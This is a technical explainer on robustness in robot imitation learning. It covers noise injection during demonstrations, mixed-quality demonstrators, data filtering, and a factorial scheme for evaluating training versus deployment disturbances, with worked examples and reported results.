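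## When do disturbances in the demonstrations help?

In noise injection, a program adds a small random movement to each of the expert's commands before it reaches the motors, but records the original command. The recordings then include states away from the usual path and the expert's corrections, both of which ordinary demonstrations lack.

Suppose in the peg task the expert commands a movement straight down, and the noise shifts the hand 2 mm to the left. The log stores "straight down". At the next step the part is 2 mm off, so the expert moves it back to the right, and the log stores that correction too.

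One disturbed step in the log is enough to tell apart the two worlds that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed. Their demonstrations all had $x=0$, so they didn't show how to react to other values. In world A, the expert's full rule for the first action is $a_x=-1.2x-0.3y$, which brings $x$ back to zero in one step. If a push moves $x$ to 0.1, the expert adds $-0.12$ to the usual action. An expert who corrected $x$ equally fast in world B would add $+0.095$. In either world, a policy that copies the expert's correction is stable.

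### DART

Weak noise produces few useful corrections, while strong noise can make the task impossible for the expert. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, proposed noise that resembles the errors the trained policy will make. Nobody knows those errors before the policy exists, so DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) estimates them in rounds:

1. The expert gives a batch of demonstrations under the current noise, which can be zero in the first round.
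2. A policy learns by cloning from all the demonstrations so far.
3. The program compares the policy's actions with the expert's intended actions in recorded states, and measures how large the differences are in each direction.
4. It scales these differences to match a guess of the final policy's error, and uses noise of that size and shape for the next batch.

For Gaussian noise, the third and fourth steps amount to

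$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi_E(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}\Big],\qquad \Sigma=c\,\hat\Sigma,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the current policy, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new noise and $c$ is the scale factor. Suppose the policy's movements typically differ from the expert's by 4 mm sideways and 1 mm vertically. With $c=3$, the variances triple, so the typical pushes are $\sqrt3$ times as large, about 6.9 mm and 1.7 mm. A factor above 1 makes sense when data are scarce, because the policy will probably make larger errors in its own rollouts than in the expert's states.

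The supporting theory is weak. If each step's loss lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total loss over $T$ steps on its own states differs from its loss on the disturbed demonstrations by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the policy's rollouts differ from those demonstrations. Laskey and colleagues prove that without noise, $D$ is infinite if the policy makes any errors, because a deterministic expert never produces the policy's trajectories. They also prove that Gaussian noise makes $D$ finite. But the two losses can't differ by more than $T$, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below 2.

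The experiments were more persuasive. On four simulated robots, DART matched DAgger, the method that asks the expert to label the learner's own states. Plain cloning did worse on two of them, Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, DART needed a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert. Running such poor policies on a real robot could be dangerous.

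A simpler baseline, with equal noise in every direction, performed badly, probably because the noise was too strong rather than because it had the wrong shape. Its variance was 1 for each of the robot's controls, or between 3 and 17 in total. In another of the paper's tests, noise with randomly chosen shapes did as well as DART when its total variance was 0.5, while much stronger or weaker noise could cause far higher losses.

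### Noise with human demonstrators

Noise injection is also easier for people than labelling a robot's mistakes afterwards. In a Robohub article also titled *DART*, Laskey, Lee and Goldberg (2017) explain that people normally adjust their actions as they see the results. With DAgger, they must label what the robot should have done without seeing what would have followed. In a study of ten people who taught a robot to separate objects, cloning did better than DAgger. The researchers suspect that the labelling added systematic errors.

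Laskey and colleagues tested DART with four people who had experience in robotics. Each taught a robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. They gave ten demonstrations without noise and then 30 more under each method, so every policy learned from 40. Over 20 trials per policy, cloning succeeded 49% of the time on average, compared with 79% for DART with $c=3$ and 72% with $c=6$. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the stronger noise may have been too much for the demonstrators, though with four people the difference between the two settings could be chance.

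Disturbances can also help by adding failures to the demonstrations. A bed-making robot had to choose where to grasp the sheet, then decide whether to try again or move to the other side of the bed. Successful demonstrations contained few failed grasps, so a cloned policy had little opportunity to learn what failure looked like. Adding noise to the choice of grasp produced more failures to learn from. When the researchers put unfamiliar objects on the bed, the policy trained with this noise (DART) covered 97% of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63% for the cloned policy. The objects were a different disturbance from the injected noise, so the added variety seems to have helped with more than the errors the noise imitated.

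### Fixed noise in a single round

DART assumes that the noise should follow the learner's errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves that fixed noise can be enough, with a simpler procedure:

1. The expert performs some of the trajectories, for example half, without noise.
2. In the others, each command receives a random shift that is equally likely to point in any direction and is no larger than a set noise level, $\sigma$. The log keeps the intended action.
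3. A policy learns from all the trajectories by ordinary cloning.

The expert gives all the demonstrations before any policy exists. If half of the trajectories are clean, the main theorem guarantees

$$\text{rollout error}\;\le\; C\,\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,\times\,\text{error on the mixed demonstrations},$$

where both errors are sums of squared distances and $C$ doesn't depend on the horizon. So the worst-case amplification grows in proportion to $T$, instead of exponentially as it can without noise.

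The theorem requires a deterministic expert who reacts only to the current state and whose control is incrementally stable, so that the effects of pushes fade. The physics, the expert and the learned policy must also be smooth, meaning that their response to a small change in state varies gradually, and $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness. Unlike the theorem on action chunking, this theorem doesn't require the robot to be stable without feedback. The smoothness condition is doubtful for manipulation, because forces change abruptly when a part touches a peg.

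A tighter bound applies if very large policy errors are rare compared with typical ones. The rollout error is then at most a constant times the error on the clean demonstrations, plus a term proportional to $T/\sigma^4$ times the *square* of the error on the mixture. With $T=100$, $\sigma=0.5$ and both demonstration errors at 0.001, the first bound gives 0.4 and the second 0.0026, ignoring constants. Once the policy is accurate, the length of the task and the noise level hardly affect the bound. This suggests that the expert needs to provide enough disturbed trajectories to make the policy stable, but doesn't need to keep adding more as tasks get longer.

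### Why noise reaches the directions where errors grow

Injected noise enters the physics through the motor command, just as the policy's own errors do, so the physics shrink or magnify both alike. For small deviations from the expert's path, the spread of the disturbed states is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t\,\delta_t^{\top}\big]\;\approx\;\sigma^2\,W_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the deviation at step $t$. The matrix $W_t$, called the *controllability Gramian*, adds up the remaining effects of all earlier pushes. It is large in directions where deviations persist or grow, and small where they quickly disappear.

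Suppose the expert's control removes 10% of a sideways deviation at each step but 90% of a vertical one. Independent random pushes with a typical size of 1 mm in each direction then spread the recorded states by about 2.3 mm sideways and 1.0 mm vertically. Equal noise therefore makes the demonstrations cover a wider range sideways, where the policy's own errors would also accumulate, and nobody has to work out which directions are dangerous.

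Some directions may get almost no coverage, but the paper proves that this does little harm because the policy's errors barely grow in those directions. Curvature in the physics can still push the robot slightly into them, but only by an amount proportional to the square of the original deviation. A policy that is accurate on the expert's path and reacts correctly to small deviations in the sensitive directions therefore stays close to that path. The expert can demonstrate the necessary corrections in advance, without labeling states from the learner's rollouts. The paper leaves open how much such labels would add.

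The argument covers only disturbances that act like an error in the command. If someone moves the part while the robot is reaching for it, the new arrangement may be one that no command could have produced. Noise in the motor commands can't provide examples of such situations.

### Why clean demonstrations are still necessary

If the expert always performs the task with noise, the recordings can miss the path the expert would follow without it. The paper illustrates this with a system that follows $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$ and an expert who chooses $a_t=-s_t$. Without noise, the expert reaches zero in one step and stays there, whereas with noise, each later state equals the latest random disturbance.

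When the robot has many controls, nearly all random pushes of this kind have a length close to $\sigma$, so the recordings contain almost no states near zero. A policy can match every recorded action exactly and still take a wrong action at zero, where it will end up when it runs without noise. The possible action error is proportional to $\sigma^2$ and to how sharply the policy is allowed to bend. The squared rollout error is therefore proportional to $\sigma^4$, so doubling the noise can make it 16 times as large. More disturbed trajectories don't help unless there are extremely many of them, but a single clean trajectory would reveal the mistake.

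When a policy is trained only on disturbed trajectories, stronger noise gives better coverage but a larger remaining error, so the best noise level falls as the policy becomes more accurate. Adding clean trajectories removes this trade-off, so the noise can be as strong as the smoothness condition allows.

### Tests on HalfCheetah and Humanoid

The paper compared fixed noise with DAgger and DART on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Trained networks acted as experts, and each rollout lasted up to 300 steps. Half of the trajectories in the fixed-noise method were clean. DAgger and DART used the same total number of trajectories, divided into five rounds. The researchers trained five policies for each setting and ran each policy 100 times.

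On HalfCheetah, with noise levels from 0.01 to 1, stronger noise in the demonstrations gave higher returns, and the best settings performed about as well as DAgger and DART. On Humanoid, with noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25, fixed noise reliably improved performance, while DAgger and DART could do worse. The paper attributes this to DAgger spending some of its data on poor rollouts and DART shaping its noise too aggressively. The published Humanoid curves have no error bars, so the ranking of methods there is less certain than the main finding that one round of data collection can compete with several.

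It made a large difference whether the demonstrations recorded the intended or the disturbed actions. On HalfCheetah, a noise level of 1 shifts each control by about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. Policies that learned from the intended actions improved under this noise, whereas those that learned from the disturbed actions failed badly. The share of clean trajectories mattered less, and with $\sigma=0.5$ it made little difference once there were enough disturbed trajectories. The error described in the negative result therefore seems to have been small on this task.

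The noise in these experiments was much weaker than the equal noise that failed in the DART experiments. At the highest level on HalfCheetah, the total variance was 1, compared with 6 for the DART paper's baseline on the same type of robot. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different versions of the task, but it again suggests that the baseline failed because its noise was too strong.

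### When the expert can't keep up

Beyond some point, stronger noise makes even simulated experts fail instead of recover. Humanoid rollouts end when the figure falls over, and the researchers set the maximum noise level so that the expert still completed about 80% of the possible steps.

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a related trade-off using two quantities. *Action divergence* is the mismatch between the expert's and the learned policy's actions in the same states. *Transition diversity* is the variety of next states that can follow the same state and action. The paper found that more transition diversity improved performance until the data covered the states too sparsely. It also found that collecting a wider range of states can increase action divergence, so more variety does not always help.

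Noise injection fits this account well if the expert responds perfectly, because it varies the next state while the intended actions stay consistent. Human experts may not respond perfectly. Suppose a person takes 0.3 seconds to react to a push and the log stores ten actions per second. The next three recorded actions were meant for the original path, but the log pairs them with displaced states. A policy trained on such pairs will probably learn corrections that are too weak, and more demonstrations with the same delay won't fix this. The theory behind DART assumes that noise doesn't affect the expert's choices, which Laskey and colleagues acknowledge may be false for people.

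### When the expert has a hidden plan

Noise can also make an expert's intentions harder to infer. Zeng and colleagues tested noise with a scripted expert on a simulated task, screwing a leg into a table top. The script moves through hidden stages, such as aligning the leg and inserting it, and doesn't return to an earlier stage. If a push moves the robot back across a stage boundary just after the script has changed stage, the script continues with the new stage. The log may then contain two different actions for the same position, one from each stage.

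Noise also makes the expert's plan harder to infer. The robot's velocity or a series of camera frames normally shows where the expert is heading, but with noise it also reflects the random pushes. Zeng and colleagues gave the policies only one frame and no velocity reading, to separate the effect of noise on compounding errors from this loss of information.

The experiments disturbed between 10% and 40% of the trajectories and tested five noise levels. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 5 mm, compared with commanded movements of up to 25 mm. Moderate settings raised the success rate, whether the policy executed one action at a time or eight or more. Settings with noise that was too weak or too strong, or with too few clean trajectories, lowered it. So noise injection can work outside the conditions of the theorem, which excludes experts with hidden plans, but it needs tuning.

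Noise also makes it harder for a policy to predict several actions at once. After a push, the expert's actions correct a deviation that could not be predicted from the earlier state, so the same state can precede many different sequences of recorded actions. This matters most for policies that execute long chunks of actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* found that noise could add to the benefit of chunking on the tool-hang task, but warned that with long chunks it creates uncertainty instead of useful corrections.

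### When some demonstrations are poor

DART can become unstable when skilled and unskilled demonstrations are mixed. Suppose a good operator moves an excavator's bucket at 10 cm per second and a poor one, in the same state, moves it at 6. A policy trained with squared loss learns to move it at 8, so it differs from each operator by 2 cm per second, however much data it has. DART treats this difference as an error that the policy will make in deployment, and adds a matching amount of noise to the next demonstrations. The noise makes those demonstrations worse, which can lead to still more noise.

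In *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement*, Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) tested DART on a simulated excavator that had to clear soil in three scoops. Each round contained one good demonstration, which dug about a metre deep, and one poor one, which dug too shallowly. The noise DART injected kept increasing, and the demonstrations began to oscillate dangerously. The final policy was fairly steady but dug too shallowly.

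The TAW-DI method scores each demonstration by how much soil it moved, then weights it by that score when training the policy and fitting the noise. With this weighting, the noise levelled off and the policy came close to the good demonstrations. DART could do this too if it received only the good demonstrations, but it learned more slowly, evidently because the poor ones contained some useful movements.

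Tahara and colleagues repeated the comparison on a scale excavator that scooped plastic beads. Two people each gave five good and five deliberately poor demonstrations. TAW-DI matched the good demonstrations and did significantly better than cloning and DART, although the researchers ran each policy only three times. The method needs a reliable score for every demonstration. The amount of soil moved is easy to measure, but on the peg task, a score based only on whether the part ended up on the pegs would give full weight to a clumsy demonstration that succeeded by luck.

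## Why can a learner withstand one kind of disturbance and fail under the other?

Pushes during data collection taught some learners to recover, while poor demonstrators spoiled others. Neither effect needs a complicated robot. Both appear in a system with one number for its state and one for its action, which serves here as an illustration and not as an experiment:

$$x' = 1.2x + u .$$

Let $x$ be the sideways deviation of a part from its peg. Without correction, the deviation grows by 20% per step. The expert applies $u=-0.9x$, so each step leaves 30% of the deviation. The learner uses the policy $u=-kx$ and has to learn only the *gain* $k$. Each step multiplies the deviation by $1.2-k$, so the learner recovers from a push if $k$ lies between 0.2 and 2.2.

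### Demonstrations that stay at zero

If the expert starts at $x=0$ and nothing disturbs the demonstrations, every recorded state and action is zero. Since $-k\cdot 0=0$ for any $k$, every gain fits the data perfectly, and more demonstrations of this kind add no information. Gradient training leaves $k$ at its initial value unless the usual penalty on large weights is applied, which pulls it to 0.

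A cloner with $k=0$ performs perfectly until something pushes it, but a push of 0.01 then grows to $0.01\times1.2^{40}\approx14.7$ in 40 steps. Errors in the recorded actions, however, do not affect this cloner. If the recorded actions were zeros plus random errors, every gain would fit them equally badly, and the penalty would still lead to $k=0$.

The cause is the same as in the two worlds that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed, but their theorem doesn't cover this system. Their bound for unstable systems requires a state with enough dimensions, and they describe ways to avoid it in one dimension. For example, a policy with memory could wait one step after the push, measure the change from 0.01 to 0.012, compute the factor of 1.2 and cancel it. The policy $u=-kx$ can't do this because it has no memory.

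### Pushes with correct labels

Now suppose something pushes the expert to $x=0.1$ once, and the log stores the expert's command, $-0.09$. Only $k=0.9$ fits this record, so after a later push of 0.01, the cloner reduces the deviation to 0.003 in one step and 0.0009 in two.

If random pushes disturb the command at every step and the log stores the disturbed command, the estimated gain scatters around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about $0.95/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ recorded steps, or 0.21 for 20 steps. Stronger pushes don't reduce this scatter, because they increase the label errors as much as they spread out the states.

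### A poor demonstrator who dominates the fit

Let a good demonstrator with gain 0.9 and a poor one with gain 0.1 each start at $x=1$ and record 20 steps, with every action logged correctly. The good demonstrator's deviation soon vanishes. The poor one's grows by 10% per step and reaches 6.1 in the last recorded state. Least squares gives

$$\hat k=\frac{0.9\,S_{\text{good}}+0.1\,S_{\text{poor}}}{S_{\text{good}}+S_{\text{poor}}}=\frac{0.9\times1.10+0.1\times210.8}{1.10+210.8}\approx0.104,$$

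where $S$ is the sum of the squared states in each recording. With this gain, deviations grow by 9.6% per step.

Half of the recorded steps are good, but the fit weights each step by the square of its state, which gives the poor demonstrator 99.5% of the weight. Recording more such pairs does not change $\hat k$. Raising it above 0.2 would take 28 good demonstrations for every poor one. The problem does not show up in the training error either, because on these recordings the expert's gain of 0.9 has about 190 times the squared error of the fitted gain of 0.104.

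The damage is this severe partly because the policy has only one gain. A flexible network could learn strong corrections below $x=1$, where only the good demonstrator went, and weak ones above it. It would recover from small pushes but diverge after large ones.

### A learner that practises

An adversarial learner receives only the demonstrations that stayed at zero, but it can practise. It adds random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its actions, and its reward is $-x^2$, which falls with the distance between its state and the recorded ones. For a stable gain, the variance of its states settles at

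$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-(1.2-k)^2},$$

which is smallest at $k=1.2$. The learner therefore learns to cancel any deviation in one step, a recovery that the expert never showed. The noise is essential, since a learner that started at zero and never left it would earn the same reward with every gain.

Squared distance may give the learner more guidance than the discriminator it replaces. The recorded states are all exactly zero and the noisy learner's states almost never are, so the original GAIL classifier could saturate here and favour no gain over another.

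GAIL compares actions as well as states. The recorded actions are also zero, so a reward of $-(x^2+u^2)$ would be a fair analogue, and it lowers the best gain to about 0.79. The learner's recovery therefore depends on how the reward weighs states against actions, and it differs from the expert's in both versions.

The poor demonstrator would mislead this learner too, since half of the mixed trajectories run away from zero.

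### Four gains under three deployments

The table shows the long-run factor by which a deviation grows or shrinks at each step. The policy recovers if this factor is below 1 and fails if it is above 1. With the delay, each command responds to the state from one step earlier. In the last column, the physics have changed from $x'=1.2x+u$ to $x'=2x+u$.

| Training | Gain | Push only | Push and delay | Push and changed physics |
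|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, demonstrations at zero | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Cloning, pushed demonstrations | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Cloning, good and poor demonstrators | 0.104 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| Practice, scored on distance from zero | 1.2 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

The two policies that recover from a plain push fail under different disturbances. A gain of 1.2 is strong enough for the changed physics, but with a delay it keeps correcting deviations that have already shrunk, so the state overshoots zero by more each time. The expert's gain of 0.9 is low enough to work with the delay but too low for the changed physics. Even among disturbances in deployment, then, making a policy more robust to one can make it less robust to another.

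### What each disturbance acts on

A disturbance in the demonstrations affects the policy through the data it is fitted to. It can change the recorded actions, as a faulty log does, or change where the recorded states lie and how much each one counts, as the push and the poor demonstrator did. A disturbance in deployment does not change the policy, but it puts the system in states, or under physics, that the recordings may not cover. The policy's response there depends on what shaped it beyond the recordings, which may be an expert's corrections, practice, or the default behaviour of the training procedure.

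Remedies therefore often help with only one kind of disturbance. A loss that is robust to wrong labels adds no new states to the training data, so the first cloner in the table stays at gain 0. Noise injection does add new states, but it relies on the demonstrator's responses to them, which are bad if the demonstrator is poor.

The default behaviour can matter a good deal on real robots. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) penalises a policy for reacting to a change in one state while ignoring the same change in a nearby state. For example, a robot closing a coffee machine should ignore a banana that has moved on the counter, wherever the arm is. On three tasks with a real arm, the penalty raised a diffusion policy's average success rate from 18% to 57% without extra data.

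In their simulations, penalties that only made the policy less sensitive to its state often did worse than plain cloning. The example suggests one reason, since such a penalty would produce $k=0$ from the demonstrations at zero. But the consistency penalty couldn't help the cloner in the example, because any fixed gain already responds the same way everywhere.

### Filtering can remove the recoveries

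Suppose a dataset pools all the recordings from the example: the expert at zero, the expert after a push, and the poor demonstrator. A filter that keeps only the recordings staying closest to zero removes both the poor demonstrator and the pushed expert, whose recording is the only evidence about the gain. Ranking the recordings by how close to zero they end would keep the pushed expert, who returns to zero, and drop the poor demonstrator, who doesn't.

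The filters developers use often resemble the first kind. *π0.5* (2025), which describes a household robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence, reports that the final training stage used only successful robot episodes below a fixed length. That rule excludes failures and needlessly slow runs, but probably also some runs in which the robot made a mistake, recovered and finished late. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), developers frequently discard failed and near-failed runs.

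The company's earlier paper, *π0* (2024), states that high-quality data rarely contain mistakes, so they don't teach a policy to recover from them, while low-quality data alone don't teach it to act efficiently. The policy is therefore trained on a broad dataset first and a curated one afterwards. This order is meant to let the policy keep the corrections it learned in the first stage while behaving like the good demonstrations whenever it can.

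The argument that filtering reduces coverage is stronger than the direct evidence for it. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* found that filtering usually helped, but on the harder of two tasks with a real robot arm, putting a pen in a cup, training on all the data did slightly better than training on the selected half. The paper attributes this to hard tasks needing more data even when the quality is poor, an explanation that concerns the quantity of data as much as recovery.

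In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, Bedi (2026) compared seven ways of filtering demonstrations on a simulated task of carrying a bowl to a plate. In 64 of the 80 demonstrations, the gripper opened too early and dropped the bowl. The filter that best separated good demonstrations from bad produced a policy that succeeded 13% of the time, while a less accurate filter produced one that succeeded 90% of the time. Bedi explains this partly by the fact that a filter can discard good demonstrations that resemble bad ones, which leaves gaps in the states that the remaining demonstrations cover.

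That may not be the main cause here. Each filter kept 60 demonstrations, of which only 16 could be good, so at least 44 bad ones always remained, and the results may depend mostly on which ones. The experiment is better evidence that a filter's accuracy at spotting bad demonstrations poorly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found a worse outcome, in which two filters rated defective demonstrations above clean ones and produced worse policies than no filtering.

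Another option is to keep the untidy recordings and label them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a later Physical Intelligence model on demonstrations of mixed quality, including failures. During training, the model also received each episode's length, a human quality score from 1 to 5, and marks on segments that contained mistakes. When the robot runs, the operator asks for fast, high-quality behaviour without mistakes. They report that with this extra context, mixed-quality data didn't hurt performance.

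In the example, labeling each demonstrator would let the policy learn two gains, 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "poor", and the user would request the good one. But labels don't add good actions to the data. Only the poor demonstrator went above $x=1$, so a flexible network would still have to extrapolate the good demonstrator's actions there.

### Would enough varied data solve both problems?

More varied data can help by covering more states and making good examples outnumber bad ones, but only if it contains consistent, correct actions in the states where the policy goes wrong. In the example, a single push was enough to reveal the right gain. However, the recordings at zero and the pairs of good and poor demonstrators don't improve with size, so small datasets don't explain all these failures.

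In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simulated household robot that picks up trash. They fine-tuned copies of a strong existing policy, each on about nine to ten hours of different added data. For the recovery data, an AI agent wrote programs that took over from states in which the policy had failed. The score is the share of the task's goals that the robot had met by the end of each episode, averaged over 40 test episodes.

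| Added data | Score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 42.5% |
| More successful demonstrations | 0.64 | 35% |
| Recoveries, a separate program for each failure | 0.27 | 20% |
| The same, with altered copies of each failure | 0.48 | 37.5% |
| Recoveries, one program for each type of failure | 0.76 | 50% |
| The same, with altered copies of each failure | 0.84 | 58% |

More successful demonstrations barely changed the score, much as more recordings at zero would not have helped the cloner. Recoveries helped only if similar failures had similar solutions. Qi and colleagues attribute the fall to 0.27 to inconsistent recoveries. The robot can reach the same hand position with many combinations of arm, trunk and base, and separately written programs chose different ones. This problem does not arise in the one-dimensional example, because the average of two gains that recover also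 recovers. With 40 episodes on one task, the small differences are uncertain, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.84 is hard to explain by chance.

Where the variety falls also matters. *Robotic Data Inoculation* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared undisturbed demonstrations with two kinds of disturbed ones, in which either random noise or a program learning to make the task succeed altered the operator's commands. The theory was that the program's mistakes would resemble those of a policy trained on the same data. The table gives the success rates of cloned policies on a real robot arm.

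| Task | Undisturbed | Random noise | Learned disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a cable through a tight hole | 37% | 48% | 66% |
| Balancing two cubes on a third | 38% | 40% | 50% |
| Removing a keycap from a keyboard | 63% | 69% | 72% |

The standard errors range from 3 to 9 percentage points, so the keycap results don't show a clear difference between the methods. With the cubes, nearly all failures happen as the gripper places and releases them. Operators made most of their corrections in that phase when the disturbances were learned, but with random noise they made many of them afterwards, as the empty gripper moved away. Those later corrections added variety to the recordings where it was of little use to the policy.

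Some deployment disturbances would make a learner fail even if it had trained on a complete and consistent dataset from the original system. In the example, any gain between 1 and 2.2 would let the learner recover under both the original and the changed physics, but the expert uses a gain of 0.9, and recording the expert in more states would only give the learner more examples of that gain.

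## How can an evaluation separate the two kinds of robustness?

A single score from a noisy test can't show whether a policy learned badly from disturbed demonstrations or copes badly with disturbances in deployment. Ma's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *From Adversarial Imitation Learning to Robust Batch Imitation Learning* (2020), argued that imitation learning had no established set of metrics, proposed one, and applied it to behavioral cloning and GAIL. The results challenged the consensus that GAIL is the better method, and Ma attributed any apparent advantage to a "non-standard training methodology" in earlier work. Both methods were also vulnerable to demonstrations that mix optimal and degraded trajectories. Ma then proposed DRBIL, an algorithm that learns without interacting with the environment and withstood degraded demonstrations in simulated robot tasks.

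Ma's abstract doesn't name the methodology. One candidate is subsampling, which Ho and Ermon used in the original GAIL experiments to thin out their expert trajectories before training. Keeping one step in 20, for example, reduces a run of 1,000 steps to 50 examples spread along the whole path. A cloner then loses 95% of the recorded expert actions, while GAIL can partly make up for the gaps by practising. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank (2021) argue that subsampling makes little practical sense, because most of the effort goes into collecting trajectories, and that cloning improves without it. A well-tuned GAIL still performed strongly in their own tests, so subsampling is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

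Both of Ma's findings concern training, so an evaluation needs to measure robustness in deployment separately. The way researchers prepare the demonstrations can change the undisturbed score, which is the baseline for any measure of robustness. Degraded trajectories are a disturbance to the demonstrations.

### A grid of training and deployment levels

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two factors, can separate them:

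1. Prepare demonstrations at several disturbance levels $\delta$, where $\delta=0$ means undisturbed.
2. Train several policies at each level, with different random seeds.
3. Run every policy at several deployment levels $\eta$ and record the average score $J(\delta,\eta)$, which can be a return or a success rate.

With $m$ disturbed levels of $\delta$ and $n$ of $\eta$, training and test robustness are

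$$R_{\text{train}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{J(\delta_i,0)}{J(0,0)},\qquad R_{\text{test}}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{J(0,\eta_j)}{J(0,0)} .$$

Each fraction is a *retention ratio*, the score under a disturbance divided by the undisturbed score. $R_{\text{test}}$ compares the same trained policies under different conditions. $R_{\text{train}}$ compares policies from separate training runs, so it also reflects chance differences between runs and needs more seeds.

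The *interaction* measures how the two disturbances combine:

$$I(\delta,\eta)=J(\delta,\eta)-J(\delta,0)-J(0,\eta)+J(0,0).$$

The interaction between the two disturbances is zero if the loss from both together equals the sum of the separate losses, positive if the joint loss is smaller, and negative if it is larger. These definitions come from ordinary experimental design and are not an established standard in imitation learning.

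The following success rates are invented.

| Method | Demonstration level | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $\delta=0$ | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| A | $\delta=1$ | 63% | 54% | 45% |
| A | $\delta=2$ | 36% | 27% | 18% |
| B | $\delta=0$ | 90% | 63% | 36% |
| B | $\delta=1$ | 81% | 54% | 27% |
| B | $\delta=2$ | 72% | 45% | 18% |

Both methods average 54% over the nine cells. Method A has a training robustness of 0.55 and a test robustness of 0.85, and method B has the reverse. A therefore suits someone with clean recordings and a workplace with many disturbances, and B suits the opposite case. If an experiment always raised both disturbances together, both methods would score 90%, 54% and 18%, so the results would not show how they differ. The noisiest version of the peg experiment by Drolet and colleagues has this limitation.

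### A measured grid

*Data Quality in Imitation Learning* contains a real grid of this kind for cloning. In the Square task, a simulated arm picks up a square nut and places it over a peg. A script gave 200 demonstrations at each of five noise levels, and each cloned policy then ran at all five. The noise randomly shifted the robot's movement at every step, but the demonstrations were recorded with the script's intended actions. The table shows average success rates over three datasets per level.

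| Noise in demonstrations | Deployment 0.05 | Deployment 0.1 | Deployment 0.2 | Deployment 0.3 | Deployment 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.7% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 12.0% | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 69.7% | 69.0% | 57.3% | 50.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.2 | 67.7% | 68.7% | 82.0% | 74.3% | 50.3% |
| 0.3 | 47.0% | 53.3% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| 0.4 | 31.3% | 37.7% | 48.3% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

The grid has no level without noise, so the baseline is 0.05. With that baseline, training robustness is 0.97 and test robustness is only 0.43. The training figure is an average over effects that almost cancel. In the deployment with the least noise, moderate noise in the demonstrations raised the success rate from 55.7% to nearly 70%, while strong noise cut it to 31.3%. An evaluation should therefore also report the success rate at each level of demonstration noise.

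The interaction is large. Noise of 0.2 in the demonstrations raised the success rate by 12 points in the calmest deployment, and deployment noise of 0.3 lowered the baseline policies' success rate by 43.7 points. If these effects added up, success with both would be 24%. The measured rate is 74.3%, an interaction of +50.3 points. We would expect this if the policy learned corrections from the noisy demonstrations and needed them mainly in a noisy deployment. Neither $R_{\text{train}}$ nor $R_{\text{test}}$ can measure this benefit, because each is computed by varying only one disturbance.

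Adding the separate losses can overstate the interaction when success is near zero, because a success rate can't fall below zero. With both noise levels at 0.4, the separate losses are 24.4 and 48.4 points. They total 72.8 points, more than the baseline success rate of 55.7%, so even a policy that failed every time would get an interaction of +17.1 points. The measured interaction is +61.1 points, so most of it is real and not a result of this limit. As a check, we can instead multiply the baseline by the fraction of success retained under each kind of noise alone. This predicts 4.1% success, still far below the measured 44%.

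In other cases the two calculations can disagree. Suppose an undisturbed policy succeeds 90% of the time, each disturbance alone reduces that to 45%, and both together reduce it to 15%. Adding the losses predicts 0%, so 15% is better than expected. Multiplying the ratios predicts 22.5%, so 15% is worse than expected. Evaluators should state which rule they use and publish all four scores.

### The practice environment

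Evaluating an adversarial learner requires a third axis, the level $\xi$ of the practice disturbance. The score becomes $J(\delta,\xi,\eta)$, and practice robustness is the average of $J(0,\xi,0)/J(0,0,0)$ over the nonzero levels of $\xi$. For cloning, the score does not depend on $\xi$.

Researchers can vary the demonstrations and the practice environment separately. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested policies under noise in deployment and included a version of GAIL that added fresh random noise to the demonstrations at every training update. The noise affected only the discriminator's training data, not the environment in which the policy practised. Fresh noise differs from a faulty log because the learner cannot memorise any particular error.

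The combination of training and deployment disturbances matters most, since a learner that has practised under noise might cope better with it later. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) tested such combinations for reinforcement learning with a known reward, using the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The study trained a standard algorithm and one designed for robustness at several levels of random noise, then tested the resulting policies at several levels. Policies trained with little noise almost always did better, even in noisy tests, and those trained with none did best. Doubling the standard algorithm's training time didn't change this.

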